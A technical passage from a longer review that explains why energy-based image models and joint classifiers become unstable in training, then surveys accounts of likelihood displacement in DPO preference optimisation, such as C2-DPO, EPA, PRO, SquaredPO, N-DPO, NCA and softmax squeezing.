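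This loss has no minimum without the penalty. The penalty makes two energies that can move independently settle at $-1/(2\alpha)$ and $+1/(2\alpha)$, which fixes their level and limits the gap between them to $1/\alpha$. Its exact strength mattered little on images of digits, where values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10 gave similar estimates of the likelihood.

Another way to fix the energy's level is to train the energy function on a second task. Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, studied models whose negative energy must also predict a measured score for each input. The squared-error loss ties each training example's energy to a known number. Beckham and Pal mention that such a model trained more steadily than one using contrastive divergence alone, though their experiments used only a small two-dimensional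 dataset.

### When one phase wins too often

Deep image models usually draw their negatives with Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise or a stored image and repeatedly applies

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_k) + \varepsilon z_k$$

where $z_k$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. Each step moves the image downhill in energy and jiggles it a little. On a steep surface the slope overwhelms the noise and the image runs straight downhill. On a nearly flat one it wanders at random.

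The sampler therefore responds to the surface that training is shaping. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, tracked this interaction through the energy gap

$$d = \text{mean energy of data} - \text{mean energy of negatives}.$$

When $d$ is negative, the data already have lower energy than the negatives, and the update widens the gap. This is called expansion. It tends to steepen the energy surface, so the next chains reach lower energies, which can make $d$ positive. When $d$ is positive, the negatives have lower energy than the data, and the update closes the gap. This is called contraction, and it tends to flatten the surface and slow the chains again.

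Nijkamp and colleagues found that such swings are part of stable training, in which expansion and contraction tended to replace each other within about four batches. Training failed when one of them repeated many times in a row. With repeated expansion, the slope can grow without limit while the energies of data and negatives move in opposite directions. Repeated contraction leads to a constant energy, the same flat surface as before, even though this loss does push up on negatives. The loss is a linear difference with no margin, so a flat surface satisfies it whenever the sampler allows training to reach one.

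Starting chains at the data makes collapse likely if the noise is too small. The chains move downhill in energy from a training image, so they nearly always end at a lower energy than they started, and almost every update is a contraction. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that this is why they knew of nobody who had trained a deep energy-based image model with ordinary contrastive divergence. Models trained with persistent chains could also collapse, after first learning some meaningful features.

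A near-zero gap between the average energies of real and generated images shows that training is stable, but not that the energy function is right. Nijkamp and colleagues found that their networks balanced the two averages after only a few updates, whether or not the chains had come close to the model's distribution. With chains started from noise, a network could balance them by adjusting its slope until the allotted steps covered the distance from noise to a plausible image. If the chains got more steps, the slope shrank in proportion. The images looked realistic after 100 steps, but much longer sampling made them oversaturated, with far lower energy than any real image. The researchers saw this defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined. To avoid it, they had to match the noise to the scale of the data and run persistent chains for 500 steps per update. Starting each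 chain from fresh noise would have taken about 20,000 steps per update.

### Controlling the slope and the sampler

Du and Mordatch limited the slope directly with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. This caps how quickly the energy can change between similar images, so Langevin steps stay a reasonable size, but it also makes the network less flexible.

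They also kept a replay buffer, a store of past negatives. Each chain started from a stored image 95% of the time and from random noise otherwise. Most negatives had therefore been through many more steps than the 60 run at each update, while the fresh starts kept the buffer varied. On images of digits, the estimated log-likelihood was between 1,925 and 2,218 with the buffer, but between 381 and 482 with persistent chains alone. Even with these measures, the sampler eventually failed, producing negatives with much higher energy than the data. Du and Mordatch typically trained until that point, which they could postpone by running more steps.

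The buffer brings a danger of its own, which became clear in classifiers. An image classifier computes a logit $f_y(x)$ for each class $y$, and, as with tokens, only the differences between logits affect its prediction. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put the logits' overall level, which is otherwise free, to use by defining the energy of the image itself as

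$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

The ordinary classification loss trains the differences between logits, and a second loss, which uses negative samples drawn by Langevin dynamics, trains their overall level. A joint energy-based model trained with both losses correctly classified 92.9% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier reached 95.8%, but the joint model could also generate images.

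Grathwohl and colleagues' training runs diverged regularly. Occasionally, the buffer of earlier samples supplied an image with far higher energy than the rest, higher even than random noise. The gradient for that image was orders of magnitude larger than for the others, and the resulting update made training diverge. They tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring unusual images, but found no such fix that stabilised training without making the model worse. A lower learning rate and more sampling steps helped, but slowed training. Often they restarted from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed.

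An exact sampler would almost never produce an image with very high energy, and the likelihood gradient would give it almost no weight. The linear difference has no such safeguard, because it pushes up the energy of every sampled negative with the same coefficient, however high that energy already is.

Du and colleagues addressed the sampler by restoring the gradient term that contrastive divergence omits. Without that term, a network can lower its loss by shaping an energy surface on which the sampler does badly, because negatives stuck at high energy widen the gap between their energy and that of real data. The restored term changes the surface so that the sampler reaches lower energies. It also favours negatives that are far from their nearest neighbours among 100 past samples, so that they do not all end up in one place.

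In tests on CIFAR-10, the energy gap soon spiked without the term. Spectral normalisation prevented this, but it limited image quality and failed in models with self-attention, a component of most modern networks. With the term, training was stable even with self-attention and without spectral normalisation. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 53.8 to 32.7 with only the part of the term that lowers the energy of samples, and to 25.1 with both parts. The term added about 20% more computation.

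Nijkamp and colleagues, however, reported that they needed no spectral normalisation and no penalties on weights or energies. They ran their chains for 100 to 500 steps, while Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 to 40, so part of the disagreement may be about how much computation is available for sampling. Many of the repairs compensate for chains that are too short.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

The joint classifiers have remained fragile. According to *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023), researchers have tried to stabilise them by bypassing Langevin sampling, using it only to refine the output of another generator, or running it in a smaller hidden space. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained the original design four times, twice with the standard Langevin sampler and twice with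 a variant. Every run used 40 sampling steps from the start, the setting Grathwohl and colleagues had adopted to rescue training in its later stages. All four reached good accuracy but diverged between epochs 115 and 132 (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

The logs of two runs include the epoch in which training collapsed. Excluding the first epoch, gradient magnitudes stayed below 32 in normal epochs, but during the collapse they peaked at about 75,000 in one run and 84,000 in the other. The average energy of the negatives jumped from about −0.3 to 37 and 38, while the average energy of the data rose only to about 1. Test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%, where guessing would give 10%. These results fit the account of a rogue image in the buffer, but Knopov had not kept the batch-by-batch records that could identify one and reports only an association.

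The energies were unreliable even while training was stable. At first, both models with the standard sampler gave photographs of house numbers lower energy than their training images. One of them was still switching between giving the house numbers lower energy and giving the training images lower energy shortly before it collapsed.

Other designs have done better. Knopov describes a method by Yin and colleagues that replaces Langevin sampling with a deterministic search within a bounded region, and trains in two stages. It reaches an FID (lower is better) of about 9 on CIFAR-10, against 38.4 for the original joint model. Other researchers combine energy-based models with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

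Score matching does away with sampled negatives. It trains the slope of the energy with respect to the input rather than its height. Since $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$ and $Z$ is the same for every $x$, the normaliser disappears on differentiation:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x)$$

The common denoising version adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training image $x$, which gives a noisy image $\tilde{x}$, and minimises

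$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \nabla_x E(\tilde{x}) - \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\sigma^2} \right\rVert^2.$$

The energy should rise in the direction of the added noise, at a rate given by the formula, so a surface that is flat or too steep doesn't match the target. Adding a constant to the energy still doesn't change the loss, but here the constant applies to every possible image, so the probabilities stay the same too.

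The method doesn't capture how data are divided between clusters separated by empty space. If one cluster holds 90% of the data and another 10%, the slopes inside each are the same as they would be with equal shares. Training at several noise levels helps, because heavy noise spreads the clusters until they overlap. Grathwohl and colleagues point to an early system that trained this way and sampled from the noisiest level down to the cleanest, and they suggest that this may explain the quality of its images.

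Equilibrium Matching, which Runqian Wang and Yilun Du introduced in 2025, uses a single surface for all noise levels. It mixes images with noise in varying proportions and trains a network to output a slope that points from the image towards the noise and shrinks to zero at the image. Real images become resting points, and following the slope downhill from noise generates new images. As in score matching, the network learns by regression on a known target, so training doesn't require running a chain.

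Dai and Du nevertheless count score matching among the contrastive methods. The noisy copies do act as a kind of negative, since training gives them higher energy than the clean image. But the loss also sets how steeply the energy should rise towards them, which the linear difference does not. Score matching also relies on inputs that can change by tiny amounts, as pixel values can. Because tokens are discrete, this form of score matching does not carry over directly to text.

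## Explanation one: the loss leaves absolute probability open

The DPO loss stays the same when both log-ratios shift by the same amount. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this property likelihood underdetermination. On this explanation, likelihood displacement is a fault in the objective, because developers want the preferred answer to become more likely but the loss doesn't require it.

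### One condition for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, make the case by counting equations. Suppose raters choose the preferred answer with odds of ten to one, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss is then lowest when $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \log 10$. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.01, so the loss reaches its minimum whenever

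$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = 20\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three of its solutions.

| Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Average DPO loss | $(\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l))^2$ | Cost of comparisons with all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.305 | 13.6 | 1.26 |
| 0.063 | 0.0032 | 0.934 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.305 | 30.5 | 1.60 |

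Both probabilities move the way developers intend only in the middle row. In the top row both rise, and in the bottom row both fall, leaving the preferred answer with a fifth of its original probability. The two can rise together only so far, because they cannot add up to more than 1, but they can keep falling toward zero.

In practice, DPO treats every label as certain. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. Asadi and colleagues reply that developers stop training at some finite gap, so the absolute probabilities are still left open. The weight on each pair also shrinks as the gap widens. If the preferred answer has lost probability by then, further training on that pair does little to restore it.

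Their remedy, which they later renamed C2-DPO, adds the missing equation. It requires

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$$

for some increasing function $\varphi$. The two probabilities then cannot both rise or both fall, so at the optimum the preferred answer gains and the rejected one loses. If $\varphi$ is the logarithm, the two log-ratios must add to zero. Asadi and colleagues enforce this softly, by adding a multiple of $(\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l))^2$ to the loss, much as Du and Mordatch penalised the size of their two energies. If $\varphi$ leaves probabilities as they are, the pair's total stays fixed, and the preferred answer can gain at most what the rejected one had.

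The logarithmic version did better in their tests and beat ordinary DPO on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. But they found that raising the preferred answer's probability did not always give the best model. They infer that the best results usually come from making some unseen answers more likely.

### Why the softmax does not settle the level

Requiring a language model's probabilities to sum to one is not enough to fix the absolute probabilities that DPO leaves open, as Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. For any model that minimises the DPO loss, and any answer $y^*$ that the raters never compared with another, we can multiply the probability of every answer by a factor $k$ below 1 and add the leftover probability, $1-k$, to $y^*$. The probabilities still sum to one. The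 log-ratio of every compared answer falls by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same and the loss does not change.

The bottom row of the table follows from the middle row in this way, with $k = 0.063$. A prompt has endlessly many possible answers, so some are always left uncompared, and the Bradley–Terry fit never has a single best solution. The derivation of DPO guarantees the intended model only when the fit has a single best solution.

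Hong and colleagues propose a different model of preference. Instead of the chance that one answer beats another, it describes the chance that an answer beats every other possible answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

This is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative reward. Fitting it exactly, with $\beta\rho(y)$ in place of the reward, determines the difference in reward between any two answers, seen or unseen. One constant per prompt remains free. The softmax does determine this constant, because only one value makes the language model's probabilities sum to one. The proof assumes that the set of answers raters would ever rank top is finite.

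The sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer, so Hong and colleagues approximate it. Their loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)} + e^{\beta\rho(y_l)} + \sum_j e^{\beta\rho(y_j)}}$$

where the $y_j$ are weak negatives, answers that belong to other prompts. Without them the loss is DPO. With them it resembles ranking noise-contrastive estimation. Hong and colleagues chose mismatched answers because DPO had failed to separate them: after training, their log-ratios were not much lower than those of the rejected answers.

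They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, EPA won 19.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 17.4% for DPO. EPA reached 22.0% when it used all four answers that UltraFeedback supplies for each prompt. With weak negatives alone, it reached 9.4%, close to the model's 8.2% before preference training.

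The uniqueness proof applies to the exact fit, but not to EPA. EPA's loss still depends only on differences, so the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the weak negatives can all lose probability to an answer outside the batch. Adding weak negatives makes this harder, because more answers have to lose probability at once. In theory, more weak negatives should also make EPA approximate the exact fit more closely, but with one rejected answer per prompt, the win rate fell from 21.1% with one weak negative to 16.6% with six.

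### An optimiser and a regulariser

Guo and colleagues trace the missing information to a part of DPO that the usual implementation cuts short. Take two answers, let $d = \beta[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)]$, and let $p$ be the chance that raters prefer $y_1$. The average DPO loss on this pair is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Because $\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d) = d$, it can be rewritten as

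$$-\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d \;+\; \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)\right].$$

Only the left-hand part contains the raters' judgement. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, which Guo and colleagues call the optimiser. The score $s(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a randomly drawn answer, minus one half. The bracketed part, the regulariser, is smallest at $d = 0$, so it pulls the two log-ratios together.

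On one pair whose label is certain, the optimiser widens the gap with a constant force of ½. The regulariser resists with a force of $\sigma(d) - ½$, which approaches ½ as the gap $d$ grows, so the two forces nearly cancel when the gap is large. Neither part fixes the absolute level of the two log-probabilities. Adding the same amount to both leaves the regulariser unchanged because it depends only on the gap, and leaves the optimiser unchanged because its scores add to zero.

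The regulariser does not use labels, however, so developers can apply it to unlabelled answers too. If it covers every possible pair of answers, lowering the probability of both labelled answers also opens a gap between them and every unseen answer, which raises the loss. Guo and colleagues prove that at any optimum of this fuller loss, the probability of every unseen answer is its reference probability multiplied by the same constant $C$. Answers with positive scores get more than $C$ times their reference probability, and answers with negative scores get less.

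For a prompt with one labelled pair, this rules out displacement at the optimum. The new probabilities must sum to 1, so the multiples, weighted by the reference probabilities, must average 1. The preferred answer has the largest multiple, so its multiple must be above 1.

Computing the full regulariser would require going through every possible answer, and generating a sample of them is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) instead treats all unseen answers as a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which training computes anyway. The last column of the table shows the regulariser's penalty, before any weighting, for comparing each labelled answer with this hyper response. The penalty is lowest in the middle row. For paired data, one version of PRO is DPO with extra comparisons,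 in which each labelled answer ties with the hyper response.

Guo and colleagues prove that this shortcut leaves the optimal probabilities of the labelled answers unchanged. It fixes the total probability of the unseen answers but not how that total is divided among them, so some could still become more likely while others become less likely. When answers are hundreds of tokens long, the hyper response has almost all the probability before and after training, so its log-ratio stays near zero. Comparing a labelled answer with the hyper response then amounts to pulling that answer's own log-ratio back towards zero.

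PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses with every type of feedback tested. A Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback with the paired version of PRO won 20.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 29.0, compared with 19.2 for DPO.

They also tracked answer length as a sign of the problem, but this evidence is weaker. DPO's answers grew sharply longer during training, while PRO's did not. However, average length also grew from 114 to 236 with KTO, a method that scores each answer separately and should not suffer from underdetermination. Longer answers must therefore have other causes as well.

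A harder test used separate labels of "desired" and "undesired" and discarded 99% of the desired answers. The model trained with PRO's usual settings then produced repeated and meaningless tokens, and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not fix this, but strengthening the regulariser did, and the win rate rose to 57.2%, above the 53.4% reached with all the data.

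### Choosing a different divergence

DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of a family of measures of the form

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

with $f(t) = t\log t$. Other choices of $f$ give other losses, in which $f'(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the log-ratio. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask which choices avoid displacement, and arrive at two conditions:

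- The slope $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. This keeps every answer's probability above zero at the optimum, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires.
- The lowest point of $f$ must lie at $t = 1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues call such a function displacement-resistant.

The second condition is needed because DPO's derivation is ambiguous. Developers intend the penalty to cover all answers, but Pipano and colleagues show that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. Under this narrower penalty, if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, moving probability to it from a labelled answer does not lower the expected reward. The move also reduces the penalty until the labelled answer's ratio falls to the lowest point of $f$. So at the optimum, no labelled answer has a ratio above that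 point.

For the KL divergence the slope is $\log t + 1$, which is zero at $t = 1/e$. Every labelled answer, including the preferred one, ends with at most 37% of its reference probability. The fall can be much larger. If $\hat r$ is the highest reward of any unseen answer, the solution is

$$\rho(y) = -1 - \frac{\hat r - r(y)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an unseen answer whose reward is higher by 0.5 makes the labelled answer's log-probability fall by 6.

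The assumption about unseen answers is mild, since a dataset usually holds two answers per prompt and a better one probably exists. A more important limitation is that the result describes the optimum of the narrower problem. The DPO loss is compatible with both that optimum and the one developers intend, and the lemma does not establish which one training moves toward.

Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. It is DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for each answer, so the effective penalty grows as an answer loses probability. The preferred answer's term, $\beta\log t / t$, peaks at $t = e$, so raising that answer's probability beyond about 2.7 times its reference value does not lower the loss.

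They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the untrained model. χPO, a method from other researchers, uses a function whose lowest point is at 0.57.

| Passes through the data | DPO (lowest point 0.37) | χPO (0.57) | SquaredPO (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
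| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four passes, the methods ranked as the theory predicts. SquaredPO's advantage was that it did not get worse, though its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's at any point. The probabilities of preferred answers still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Among preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

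SquaredPO also complicates the argument from counting equations. Its loss still sets one condition per pair, and two very low probabilities can satisfy it. With $\beta = 1$, for instance, the difference in $f'$ between ratios of 0.107 and 0.100 is about the same as between ratios of 2.7 and 0.45. So the shape of the loss must matter as well as the number of conditions. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary for avoiding displacement but leave open whether it is sufficient.

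### Normalised rewards and outlier tokens

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute displacement to a missing normaliser. They argue that because the term $Z(x)$ cancels in the derivation of DPO, nothing in training keeps it at the right value. In their example, answers A, B and C start with likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training on a preference for B over A lowers the likelihoods of both and leaves C's unchanged. The total drops below one, and restoring it to one raises C's probability.

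A language model cannot pass through such a state. Its softmax makes the probabilities sum to one after every update, as Im and colleagues themselves note. The rewards that DPO uses are normalised too, since $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\rho(y)}$ is the sum of the trained model's probabilities, which is one. If A and B lose probability, other answers gain it in the same update. DPO does leave open how the fixed total is divided between labelled and unseen answers, as Hong and colleagues identified.

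Their remedy makes sense in those terms. It adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2,$$

which is C2-DPO's fixed total with one change: $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, $\pi^{1/|y|}$ for an answer of $|y|$ tokens. This keeps long answers from dominating, but it means that the penalty does not hold the pair's actual probability fixed. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens and a mean of 0.5. If the means move to 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty is zero, yet the pair's total probability has risen almost 7,000-fold.

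The normalised loss, N-DPO, did better than DPO on all three models that Im and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Change in general benchmarks, DPO | Change in general benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The win rates are corrected for length, and the benchmark changes are in points relative to the model before preference training. For Llama, the relative gain in win rate is about 15%, less than the "> 20%" in the paper's abstract. The same penalty gave mixed results with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model.

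Im and colleagues found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall in an answer's probability. They computed the log-ratio of each token separately. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10, which means that token's probability had fallen by a factor of about 22,000. N-DPO raised these lowest values considerably and left the overall distribution much as it was. They suggest that this concentration in a few tokens is why a model can write better answers while the preferred ones become less likely.

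They explain the penalty's effect on outliers by the gradient of a token's log-probability, $\nabla p / p$, which they describe as inversely proportional to $p$. But $\nabla p$ also shrinks with $p$, so the gradient does not grow without limit. If the logits are independent, the gradient with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$, which is near 1 for a very unlikely token and near 0 for an almost certain one. Unlikely tokens still receive most of the correction because likely ones receive so little.

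### A finite target for the preferred answer

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Huayu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each answer's score an absolute meaning. It applies the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation to the scores $r = \beta\rho$. For a preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

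The preferred answer appears once as data and, with half the weight, once as noise. Setting the derivative with respect to its score to zero gives

$$1 - \sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(r_w) = 0,$$

so $\sigma(r_w) = 2/3$ and $r_w = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Below that value the loss pushes the score up, with a force of 0.25 at the reference model and 0.82 if the score has dropped to −2. Under DPO, by contrast, a drop that leaves the gap unchanged brings no extra push. For the three solutions in the first table, the NCA loss is 2.12, 1.13 and 1.89, so it favours the middle one.

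The chosen answer's target score is finite, but reaching it can still move the model far from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score of log 2 means the answer is 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. The rejected answer has no finite target, because its loss term always pushes its score lower, though the gradient shrinks as the score falls.

Although NCA constrains absolute probability, it has not clearly outperformed DPO in practice. In Guo and colleagues' tests, NCA scored 6.03 to DPO's 5.52 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, but 17.2% to DPO's 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Hong and colleagues found that NCA scored below DPO on both benchmarks.

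### Permitted but not forced

All these arguments show that the DPO loss permits displacement. They do not show why training should produce it. Training starts at the reference model and follows one path towards one of the permitted solutions. If a network could adjust the score of every answer independently, that path would never lower the preferred answer's probability. A small DPO step raises the preferred answer's score by $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's by $\delta$, and

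$$\frac{d \log \pi(y_w)}{d\delta} = 1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l),$$

which is always positive. Starting from 0.02 and 0.01, such a network would reach the required gap at 0.061 and 0.0031, close to the middle row of the first table. Displacement therefore needs some further cause, such as parameters that the two answers share.

Guo and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the downward drift in probability. After earlier training, both labelled answers are far more likely than meaningless text. Continued training tends to erode what a model has learned, and DPO has nothing to counteract this once the gap between the two answers' probabilities is wide. However, the size of the drift must depend on more than the loss. When Pipano and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback with the same DPO loss, only 36% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass continued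 to do so in every later pass, compared with 99.6% for Llama on Reddit summaries.

The success of the repairs is also weak evidence about the cause, because a term that ties the labelled answers to their reference probabilities will reduce displacement whether the drift comes from forgetting, shared parameters or anything else. The experiments do support the narrower claim that DPO lacks a term to restore the preferred answer's probability when it falls, and that adding one reduces the drop.

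Underdetermination also can't explain the gibberish that follows gradient ascent, because that loss directly lowers the absolute probability of the unwanted text instead of comparing two answers. The open question is which outputs gain the probability that the unwanted text loses.

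## Explanation two: softmax sends freed probability to the likeliest output

When training lowers the probability of one token, we can calculate exactly which other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) that most of the gain goes to whichever token was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. This effect can also lower the probability of tokens that nobody penalised, including good ones. They use it to explain why preferred answers become less likely under DPO, and suggest it may also be why models start repeating phrases.

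### Which tokens gain

Their derivation uses a simplified model in which the hidden embedding for each context is fixed and training changes only the final matrix that converts it into logits. If one step pushes down $\log p_y$, the log-probability of token $y$, the logits change by

$$\Delta s_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta s_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

Here $\eta$ is the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the embedding. If the penalised token is rare, its logit falls by nearly $\eta$. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's probability.

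The other logits rise because of the normaliser, $Z$. Since $\log p_y = s_y - \log Z$, a gradient step can lower $\log p_y$ by reducing $s_y$ or by increasing $Z$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper, points out that raising the most likely token's logit increases $Z$ the most, so the step raises that logit more than the others.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $\eta$ is 1.

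| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After penalising the last | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| After penalising the first | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |
| After lowering only the last token's logit, by 0.95 | 0.516 | 0.309 | 0.155 | 0.020 |

Penalising the last token raises the probability of only the first, most likely token. That token gains 0.079, but the penalised token loses only 0.036, so more than half of the gain comes from the two tokens in between. Penalising the first token raises the probability of all the others. The bottom row shows that if the step lowered the last token's logit by the same amount and left the other logits unchanged, the three remaining tokens would all gain by the same proportion. Squeezing therefore comes from the rise in the other logits, not simply from probabilities having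 to sum to one.

For small steps there is a simple test for whether a token gains. Its logit rises by $\eta p_v$, while $\log Z$ rises by the average change in all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, which works out at $\eta\left(\sum_u p_u^2 - p_y\right)$. An unpenalised token therefore gains only if

$$p_v > \sum_u p_u^2 - p_y.$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.365. Penalising the last token gives a threshold of 0.315, which only the most likely token exceeds. Penalising the first token gives a negative threshold, so every other token gains probability.

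The test also explains the patterns Ren and Sutherland describe. They prove that the most likely unpenalised token always gains probability, whatever the step size. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the unpenalised tokens share the gain equally. The threshold is higher when probability is concentrated on a few tokens, as it usually is in a trained language model, and when the penalised token is already unlikely. In one of their simulations with 50 tokens, penalising a token with a probability of about 0.00001 greatly raised the probability of the most likely token and lowered that of every other token, including three that had been fairly likely. Penalising the most likely token instead moved its probability to those three and left the rest almost unchanged.

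Repeating the step makes the effect worse. If we penalise the last token five times in the example, the most likely token ends with a probability of 0.925 and the second token with 0.060. The penalised token's probability is only 0.014 after the first step, so nearly all of the most likely token's later gains come from the other two tokens.

The push stays strong as the penalised token becomes rare. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives the total size of the pushes on all the logits as $2(1-p_y)$, which is close to its maximum of 2 for a very rare token. This depends on the loss. Lowering $p_y$ instead of its logarithm multiplies every push by $p_y$, as the update in *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. The other logits still rise in proportion to their probabilities, but a penalty on a rare token has little effect. Unlikelihood training also weakens the push on rare tokens, because its gradient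 includes the odds of the penalised token as a factor. DPO and NPO lack this protection because their weights depend on how far an answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, so an answer that was very unlikely from the start still gets the full initial push.

In energy terms, the penalty raises the energy of one output. It also reverses the negative phase, which now lowers the energy of outputs in proportion to the probability the model gives them, as if the model's samples were data. In the earlier example of seven states in a row, penalising a barrier state would lower the energy of the spurious state 7 about 20 times as fast as that of state 1, where all the data are. Hopfield unlearning does the opposite and weakens the states that the network already favours.

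### Following answers through training

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models from two openly available families, Pythia and Qwen1.5, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets of judged chat answers, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared answers that the models never trained on, such as rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to other questions and random strings of words. They measured the log-probability of each type of answer every 25 updates.

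During ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, those answers became steadily more likely, while similar answers became slightly more likely and then less likely. During DPO, every type of answer measured became less likely. The preferred answer's probability fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, as expected if DPO pushes it up directly, and the rejected answer's probability fell faster than that of its rephrasings.

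This led Ren and Sutherland to ask where the probability had gone. The tracked answers had almost no probability to begin with, since a log-probability of −130, typical of a preferred answer, corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-56}$. Any large movement therefore had to be visible in the choice of individual tokens. At each position in the preferred answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, then added these up. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers only from −130 to −90.

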